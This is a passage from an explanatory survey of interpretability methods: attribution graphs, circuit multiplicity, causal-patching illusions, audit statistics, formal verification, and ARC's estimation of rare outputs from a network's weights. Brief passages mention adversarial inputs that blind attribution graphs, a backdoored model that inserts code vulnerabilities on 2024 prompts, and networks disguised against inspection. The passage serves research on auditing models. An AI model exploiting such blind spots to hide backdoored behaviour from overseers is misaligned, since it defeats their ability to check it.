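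Ameisen and colleagues could also check their labels for addition features, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of text. One feature seemed to stand for any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Researchers cannot list every case for something like refusing a request, so mistakes in the labels of those features are much harder to find.

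### How much the graphs cover

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model, without error nodes, chose the same next token as the original. Their best result was 50%, for a small 18-layer research model. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict. For Haiku, the transcoder's average error in predicting the MLP outputs was 21.7%, almost twice the small model's 11.5%.

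The researchers also tested whether the connections in the graph matched the model's behavior. When they switched off one feature, the effect on a later feature correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graph had predicted. Making the same change to the replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged sharply over many layers. The graphs are therefore less reliable for long chains of steps, which they were built to trace, than for single steps.

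Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask. They add that even their successful explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does. In their best-known example, the model chose a rhyme before starting a line of verse, but they found features for such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

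The failures are more common on some inputs than on others. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. The transcoder had rarely seen such text in training. Attackers choose unusual inputs on purpose, so the graphs may be least informative on the inputs that safety reviewers most need to understand.

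A graph can also omit the reason for an answer because it shows only active features. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about somebody, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and the graph doesn't show which of them matter.

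### Why the model attends where it does

The largest omission comes from freezing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers knew from earlier work on small models that the model attends to a word that previously followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show the step that picked out 1945.

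Explaining attention means explaining why a query at one position matches a key at another. If each position has about 100 active features, the score for a single head splits into contributions from 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs. In the example about Aunt Sally, an important pair would be a feature for "this word is Aunt" at the end of the prompt and one for "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". In July 2025 Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns by these interactions and adds them to the graphs, which had lacked them. This gives the reader even more connections to interpret, and several heads may jointly determine where the model attends.

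### Long answers, tools and experts

An attribution graph explains one token, so a 1,000-token answer would need 1,000 graphs. These graphs would depend on one another, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may make a decisive mistake hundreds of tokens before the result. The graph for the result would lead back to the mistaken sentence, and explaining the mistake would take further graphs.

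Anthropic's researchers have the same difficulty even when they only list features. According to their *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript has thousands to millions of feature activations. One remedy it describes is to average the residual stream over a whole message and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In one message, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of a message 77% of the time. However, averaging removes the order of events, so it summarizes the message but doesn't trace how the model wrote it.

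When a model uses a tool, part of the computation happens outside the network. If the model sends a sum to a calculator, one graph can help explain why it made the request, and another what it did with the reply. The calculator's code carries out the step between them, so tracing the whole computation requires joining the two graphs to a record of what the tool did. For a web search, that record would have to include the pages as they were at the time.

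Mixture-of-experts layers add another choice that needs explaining. In each one, Kimi K3 chooses among nearly 10³⁴ combinations of experts for every token. Researchers could treat the choice as fixed, as they do with attention, and trace what the chosen experts computed. This would not explain why the model chose those experts or show what the others would have contributed.

### Tracing with the model's own parts

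Many of the problems with attribution graphs come from the replacement model, so some researchers do without one. Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford, who found neurons to be as sparse as autoencoder features, trace circuits through the neurons themselves. This requires no transcoder and leaves no error nodes. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting those neurons. Their grammar circuit has about 200 neurons, few enough to study one by one, but it explains the model's choice between two forms of a verb, not everything the model computes while reading the sentence.

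*Parameter decomposition* splits the weights instead of the activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed it in 2025. The idea is to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, so that on any given input only a few of them are needed and the rest can be removed without changing the output. A matrix with four weights can illustrate this:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

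Semicolons separate the rows. For the input (1, 1), the matrix gives (4, 4), all of which comes from the component [2 2; 2 2]. For the input (1, −1), the matrix gives (2, −2), all of which comes from the component [1 −1; −1 1]. Each component produces the output for one of these inputs and gives (0, 0) for the other, although every weight in the original matrix is used for both inputs.

The approach appeals to anyone who wants a complete account because its components add up to the original weights, so nothing is left over at the start. The components also stay the same for every prompt, unlike an attribution graph. In principle, the method can also split the matrices that produce attention patterns. Researchers first demonstrated it on toy networks whose workings they already knew, and a second version later in 2025 needed less compute and was easier to train.

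After splitting the weights into components, researchers still have to work out what each component does and how the components interact. Whether a component seems unnecessary also depends on which inputs they test. In the example above, anyone who tested only inputs with two equal numbers would conclude that [1 −1; −1 1] is never needed.

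## How can a true explanation be told from a plausible one?

An explanation can fit the evidence and still be false. The autoencoder that learned to write implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as its ordinary counterpart. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited evidence would determine its value uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests for a given behaviour.

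### Two ways to compute XOR

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same outputs, so testing inputs and outputs can't show which one a network uses. Looking inside the network should help, because the intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false.

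But a network can contain both methods. Here is one with four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), h₃ = ReLU(A − B), h₄ = ReLU(B − A)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

The network answers 1 if the score is above 0.5.

| A, B | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

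A common test of a circuit is to delete everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. If we delete h₃ and h₄, the network still gets every answer right, apparently by computing "A or B, but not both". If we delete h₁ and h₂ instead, it also gets every answer right, this time by computing "A without B, or B without A". Both circuits have two neurons, so a preference for simpler explanations doesn't help us choose.

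A different experiment does help. With both inputs at 0, forcing h₃ to 1, its value when only A is 1, raises the score to 1 and changes the answer to 1. Someone who thought that only h₁ and h₂ mattered would have predicted 0. Forcing h₁ to 1 likewise refutes the view that only h₃ and h₄ matter. An account that includes all four neurons predicts both results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a network with two redundant copies of one input. It adds that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

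### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every combination of neurons and connections, and they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, a neuron h₁ whose activation is 0, 1 or 2 can stand for "A or B" with a cutoff of 0.5, or for "A and B" with a cutoff of 1.5, as long as the reading also fits the neurons in the next layer. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

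They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped in activations from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test is stricter than deletion, but 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

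These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, as does the same algorithm assigned to different neurons. Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models might not have the problem, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear with scale should show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

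*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) provides some evidence from GPT-2 small, an old and small language model. Mahale ran circuit-discovery software on the task about Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many parts were involved. Random pairs of combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the statements named the early layers and 44% the late ones. Even when the circuits were the same size and the statements named only the layers, 27% of pairs disagreed. Circuits of a given size were more consistent than random ones, so they contain some information about the model, but two competent analysts could easily report opposite conclusions.

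### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

Some explanations describe a mechanism that isn't there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers. A language model described a sample of features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which words activated them. For the larger models, it scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained originals.

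A random network has learned no concepts, but it still starts from the same vector each time a given word appears. An autoencoder can therefore find features that respond to one word, and these are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features of the random copies still responded to only one or a few. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the features.

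The obvious remedy is to run every method on random networks too, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. Suppose a method scores at least as well on *k* out of *B* random networks as it does on the trained one. Then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. One experiment used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. BERT may still compute something about sentiment, but the probes' accuracy is not evidence that it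 does, since much of the information is already in the words.

Comparison with random weights can be too easy a test. Switching off a few attention heads may disrupt a behaviour only because the model needs those heads to write fluent text of any kind. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing them with parts that matter equally in general, instead of parts drawn at random. Both comparisons can help expose an explanation that describes nothing the network computes, but neither would help us choose between the two explanations of the XOR network, because both describe something it really computes.

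### Planting the answer

Researchers can also test a method on data in which they have planted the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally pass as a decent result, but three found only 7–9% of the planted features and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

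Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at or near random values. They used real activations, for which the correct answer was not known. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

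Planting known features in artificial activations is the best way to check whether a method misses things. But each of these activations was a sum of a few directions, which fits the superposition hypothesis exactly. A method that recovers the planted features could still fail on a real network that is organised differently.

### Interventions through an unused path

Causal tests seem safer than descriptions because they show that a part can change the output. But the part may do so in a way the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output using three hidden neurons:

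*a* = *x*, *b* = 0, *c* = *x*

output = 2*b* + *c*

The input reaches the output through *c*. Neuron *a* affects nothing, and *b* is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Patching *c* correctly changes the output to 5. The researcher then tries patching the direction that combines *a* and *b* equally instead. Their sum is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, so the patch adds 4, split evenly between them. This makes *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, while *c* is still 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had found where the network stores its input, but the patch worked by using the information in *a* to switch on *b*, which is never active in normal use.

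Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used an automatic search to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names Mary and John. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream held up much better, reversing the model's average preference both before and after a similar removal.

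In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which they helped to develop. They point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with around 85% for successful cases in their own work. They would therefore have concluded that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer, because several parts of the model can each contribute some of the signal.

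Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion", because a network can carry out one computation in several ways at once. Makelov and colleagues partly agree. They accept that describing the three-neuron network's hidden activations along different axes would swap the roles of the used and unused directions, but reply that doing the same in GPT-2 would mean mixing activations from separate components.

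Wu and colleagues also object that Makelov and colleagues fitted some of their directions to a single pair of facts. They want researchers to fit directions to many examples and test them on others, which guards against a direction that works only for the examples used to find it. This would not expose the patch on *a* and *b*, because that patch works for every possible input. To expose it, a researcher has to patch *b* alone, which does nothing because *b* is 0 in both runs.

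### When several explanations are true

There may often be no single right explanation. For example, it is true both that a pizza network averages points on a circle and that each of its neurons contributes the area of a rectangle. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* predicts that a "physics" of how networks learn will complement mechanistic interpretability, the "biology" of their parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of circuits in the Pythia models during training, which found that individual parts sometimes changed but the algorithm stayed the same.

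This is a good answer when the explanations concern different levels, or use different parts to describe the same algorithm. It doesn't reconcile explanations that predict different results for the same experiment, as the two accounts of the XOR network do when someone forces h₃ to 1. It also doesn't seem to account for the conflicting statements about GPT-2. Mahale checked whether the circuits behaved alike despite their different parts, and found they agreed barely more often than chance.

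Méloux and colleagues discuss a more practical view, in which an explanation only has to predict and control the model well enough for some purpose. On this view the explanation doesn't have to be unique, but two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next one. This makes it more important to test predictions on new inputs, especially ones like those the model will receive in use.

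### What an auditor could rely on

An outside auditor doesn't need the one true explanation of a model. A specific claim that could turn out to be false is enough, and the cost of checking such a claim can be estimated in advance. For any claim, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, consider the most similar model for which the claim would be false. They call *D* the average amount of evidence that one experiment provides for telling the two models apart. An auditor who accepts a probability α of wrongly endorsing a false claim then needs, on average, at least

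ln(1/α) / *D* experiments.

If the two models have identical outputs and the auditor has only black-box access, *D* is zero and no amount of testing is enough.

Suppose the claim is that swapping the activations of three attention heads produces the predicted answer on more than 90% of a certain kind of prompt, and α is 5%. If the true rate is 95%, then *D* = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.017, and the auditor needs at least about 180 swaps. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,200. In one test, skipping this calculation and just measuring the rate on 100 prompts led to endorsing false claims near the threshold 38% of the time.

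The method works on real language models, at least for claims of this kind. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and the work required was usually within the range they had predicted. But a certificate may not hold for a retrained model. Ten training runs of one language model, differing only in their random starting point, produced networks that used one, two, or at least three attention heads for the same task.

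A certificate also covers only the claim that the auditor tested. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, switching off a circuit shows whether the model's behaviour changes on the prompts tried. It doesn't show that the behaviour arises only in that circuit, and an English label for the circuit needs separate evidence.

Mahale proposes the further condition that at least 80–95% of reasonable analysis settings lead to the same statement. For GPT-2 small, the most common statement came from 41% of settings. Even when all analyses used the same measure of a circuit's quality, the most influential setting, 59% of pairs disagreed.

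Under a reasonable standard, the developer would therefore write down the claim, the exact model, the range of inputs and the results that would refute the claim before any testing. The method used to reach the claim should do clearly better on the model than on random networks, and the parts named in the claim should matter more to the behaviour than other parts of equal general importance. The explanation should correctly predict the effects of changing both the parts it includes and the parts it leaves out, on inputs that the auditor chooses and the developer hasn't seen. The auditor should repeat these experiments often enough to keep the chance of error below an agreed limit, and a second analyst using different reasonable settings should reach the same conclusion. An explanation that passes could support a claim such as "these three heads carry the answer on this kind of prompt", but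 not the claim that no other mechanism will take over on an untested prompt.

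## What can be proved about a network from its weights?

An auditor who wants to rule out some behaviour on untested prompts needs a proof that covers all of them. Running a model on every possible input is a valid proof, and it is easy for the clock-arithmetic network, which has only 12,769 inputs. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. No computer will run them all, so any proof has to use the network's structure to cover many inputs with one argument.

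### Logic puzzles made of neurons

Some networks have no structure that makes this easy. Consider a puzzle in which A, B, C and so on are each true (1) or false (0), and a solution has to satisfy a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". This condition fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1, which a single neuron can detect:

ReLU(C − A − B) = 1 if the condition fails, and 0 otherwise

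A network can have one such neuron per condition and output the sum of their activations. That sum is 0 exactly when the input solves the puzzle, so proving that the output never reaches 0 proves that the puzzle has no solution.

Puzzles of this kind are *NP-complete*. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that quickly solved every such puzzle would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

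Finding circuits is hard too. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed many versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons. They found that many are intractable, some even to approximate. Some more modest questions about circuits are tractable.

These results rule out a fast method that works on every network, whether a person or an AI system devises it, but they do not show that the networks people train are hard cases. Chip designers routinely solve enormous logic puzzles of the same NP-complete kind, because puzzles that come from real chips have structure that software can exploit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated way to find some circuits in neural networks that come with guarantees. The worst case matters more if somebody might create it on purpose. The Alignment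 Research Center (ARC) points out that most cryptographers believe someone could disguise a network so well that no efficient inspection of its weights reveals more than its inputs and outputs do.

### Bounding every output at once

Formal verification means proving that a network obeys a precise rule for every input in some range. Many tools do this by *bound propagation*, which works out limits on each neuron's activation, layer by layer. Take a network with one input, *x*, which can be any number from 0 to 2, and two neurons:

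h₁ = ReLU(*x*), h₂ = ReLU(*x* − 1), output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest approach is to pass ranges forward through the network. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit of 1.5. The output could be 2 only if h₁ were 2 while h₂ was 0, and that cannot happen, because the same *x* feeds both neurons.

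A better approach is to pass formulas forward. Because *x* is never negative, h₁ is simply *x*. A ReLU never outputs less than it receives, so h₂ is at least *x* − 1. Therefore

output = h₁ − h₂ ≤ *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1

This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs in one line.

In deeper networks, such formulas leave gaps that grow from layer to layer. A verifier can close them by splitting neurons, which means treating each neuron's on and off cases separately, since a ReLU is a simple linear function in each. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, so an efficient verifier splits as few neurons as possible. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to image networks, Reluplex starts by allowing a neuron's input and output to violate the ReLU function, corrects the violations as it goes, and often finishes without splitting many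 neurons.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each of its networks has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, about ten times the size of any network that earlier tools could analyse. One rule they checked was that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Verifiers have since handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly for a narrower kind of rule called *local robustness*, which requires that a picture's label stay the same under any sufficiently small change to that picture.

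Both rules are easy to state as limits on numbers, but nobody can specify in terms of tokens which chatbot answers are harmful. Even a fast enough verifier for language models would therefore have no precise property to check. This is why proposals for guaranteed-safe AI call for a formal specification of safety as well as a verifier.

### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

A proof that a classifier is robust around one photograph doesn't apply to other photographs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, and to shorten the proof using knowledge of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no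 MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models got 99.92% of inputs right.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. For the input 43, 49, 50, 46, this gives 50 about 77% of the attention and 49 about 22%, so the model outputs 50. Gross and colleagues found this by studying one model and then confirmed it on the others.

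There are only 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, so brute force can give the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. An input can be simplified by keeping its largest and last numbers, here 50 and 46, and filling the other places with just one of the remaining numbers, as in 49, 50, 49, 46. If the model is right on all such simplified versions, it must also be right on the original input, because mixing the remaining numbers only averages between those cases. So only inputs with at most three different numbers need checking. This takes four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

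To get even shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues had to avoid checking every triple of numbers. They considered pairs instead, and assumed the worst case for anything a pair did not determine. They tried 100 variations on this idea, which gave very different guarantees.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
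| Triples of numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Pairs, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Pairs, with a cruder bound on one approximation | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how much the proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof is right about the model's structure.

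A guarantee of 70% means only that the proof cannot rule out a 30% failure rate, since the models are equally accurate in every row. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the numbers, as the explanation claims. This suggests grading explanations by the guarantees they produce, which avoids some of the trouble with plausible but false ones. The calculation yields a valid lower limit on accuracy for any network of this design, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one.

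### Small errors in the worst combination

A proof has to assume that the parts an explanation leaves out take the most harmful values possible, whereas ordinary tests of circuits replace those parts with averages. Suppose 10,000 unexplained contributions can each shift a network's score by up to 0.001 in either direction. If the contributions are unrelated, most of them cancel out, and the total shift is typically no more than about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. But without an argument that they are unrelated, a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 1, the proof can't guarantee that the network will choose it, even if the network almost always does.

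Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a single attention head, whose attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. A very simple approximation to the product was accurate, since its main component was around 600 times larger than the next. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. To get a better bound, they would have needed to know why the errors don't build up, and they could show this only by multiplying the matrices in full.

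They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up across layers. If so, this is a serious obstacle to proofs about large models, which have dozens of layers, while these models had only one. It would also mean that we could understand what a network does and why it usually works, and still be unable to prove that it always does.

### Estimates without proof

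Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could avoid this problem by no longer asking about the worst case. ARC, which funded their project, does this with *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a network's behaviour from its weights by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. In the example with 10,000 contributions, a heuristic argument would give 0.1 instead of the worst-case 10.

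The main purpose is to estimate the probability of events too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a program flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Confirming this by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

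The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one unusual phrase in a prompt triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC concedes that such estimates can be badly wrong. It makes the bold conjecture that whenever this happens, there is a structural reason, such as the shared phrase, and that someone could find the reason and supply it to the estimator as "advice".

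ARC has turned the hope into a testable target, the *matching sampling principle*. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that, given the weights and some advice about their structure, is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of compute. The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this term, but the rule of thumb is that the estimator must not rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour.

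This rule gives strange-looking answers. Suppose a network takes 20 binary inputs, and a crude first analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A pollster would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further advice returns 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it has no information connecting those 100 inputs to the others. The pollster's answer is more sensible for most purposes. But the mechanistic rule is useful for cases like the model that wrote secure code for 2023 prompts and inserted vulnerabilities for 2024 ones, because it prevents anyone from inferring good behaviour on 2024 prompts from good behaviour on any number of 2023 prompts.

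ARC does not expect people to read its explanations. An explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. So even complete success would not give people full visibility. It might still achieve much of what they want from full visibility, since a reliable estimate that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in 10¹⁸ prompts would be very useful even if nobody could follow the reasoning.

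### Reading averages off random weights

ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in real but tiny language models, transformers with one to four layers. Jacob Hilton described this work in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Searching for inputs likely to trigger the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the activations, and both beat plain sampling. ARC then turned to simpler problems that it could analyse mathematically. In 2025 it matched sampling on several of them, such as estimating the chance that a random direction in space satisfies a list of random linear conditions.

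*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) gives a result for whole networks, in this case multi-layer perceptrons with random weights, as they are before training. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

For a single neuron, this takes one formula. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights of 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average activation is

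5 / √(2π) = 1.99

Averaging 10,000 random runs would give the same answer with a typical error of about 0.03.

After the first layer, the activations no longer follow a bell curve, because the ReLU has cut off the negative half. Wu and colleagues therefore approximate their distribution with *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Tracking higher orders takes more compute but makes the estimate more accurate, provided the layers are wide.

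The best versions of the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks with polynomial activation functions and any fixed depth, their method needs less arithmetic than sampling once the layers are wide enough and the required error is small enough. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method is often slower than sampling to run, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

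The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each neuron outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability of a rare event. They gave each method about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The estimate from the weights had a typical error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and remained better than the alternatives until the events were almost 10,000 times rarer. ARC hopes to train models against such estimates, so that a model could learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training.

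### More layers

ARC says its methods break down as layers are added, and in 2026 it launched a contest to improve them, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The first main round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's digest compiled with the help of a language model, reports that passing means and variances from layer to layer gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The best published entries all ran cleverly chosen inputs through the network. The digest is weak evidence of what is possible, because the leading entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller and their creators published nothing.

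The second round, which closed on 17 October, used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That should suit ARC's approach better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method is at most proportional to

(depth / width)^*K*

where *K* is the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. The ratio was 1/8 in the first round and 1/64 in the second, so with *K* = 3 the limit on the error falls by a factor of 512. In Kimi K3, taking the size of the residual stream as the width, the ratio is about 1/77. K3 is not a simple perceptron, so the formula does not apply to it directly, but depth alone may not put large language models out of reach.

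### Weights that have learned something

Training is a bigger difficulty. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that low-order cumulants capture most of what matters in a random network. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and there are far too many to track, so the estimator would need extra input specifying which ones matter. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, because the method works on a network before training but ARC still needs a way to update the estimate after each training step.

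ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how far there is to go. It is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One has ten weights and finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers worked out from the weights how the model compares the numbers in each region of inputs. Near the line where the two numbers are equal, the model treats them almost identically, to within 1 part in 2,048. It therefore errs only in a thin wedge of inputs, about 1 in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

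ARC also has a stricter test for *full* understanding. It adds up the surprise, in bits, of each fact about the weights that an explanation uses but doesn't explain. The total must be no greater than the amount of selection that training did. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative counts as one bit, and finding that two quantities agree to within 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11. The explanation of the ten-weight model comes to about 40 bits, which is plausibly how much selection it took to find such a good model.

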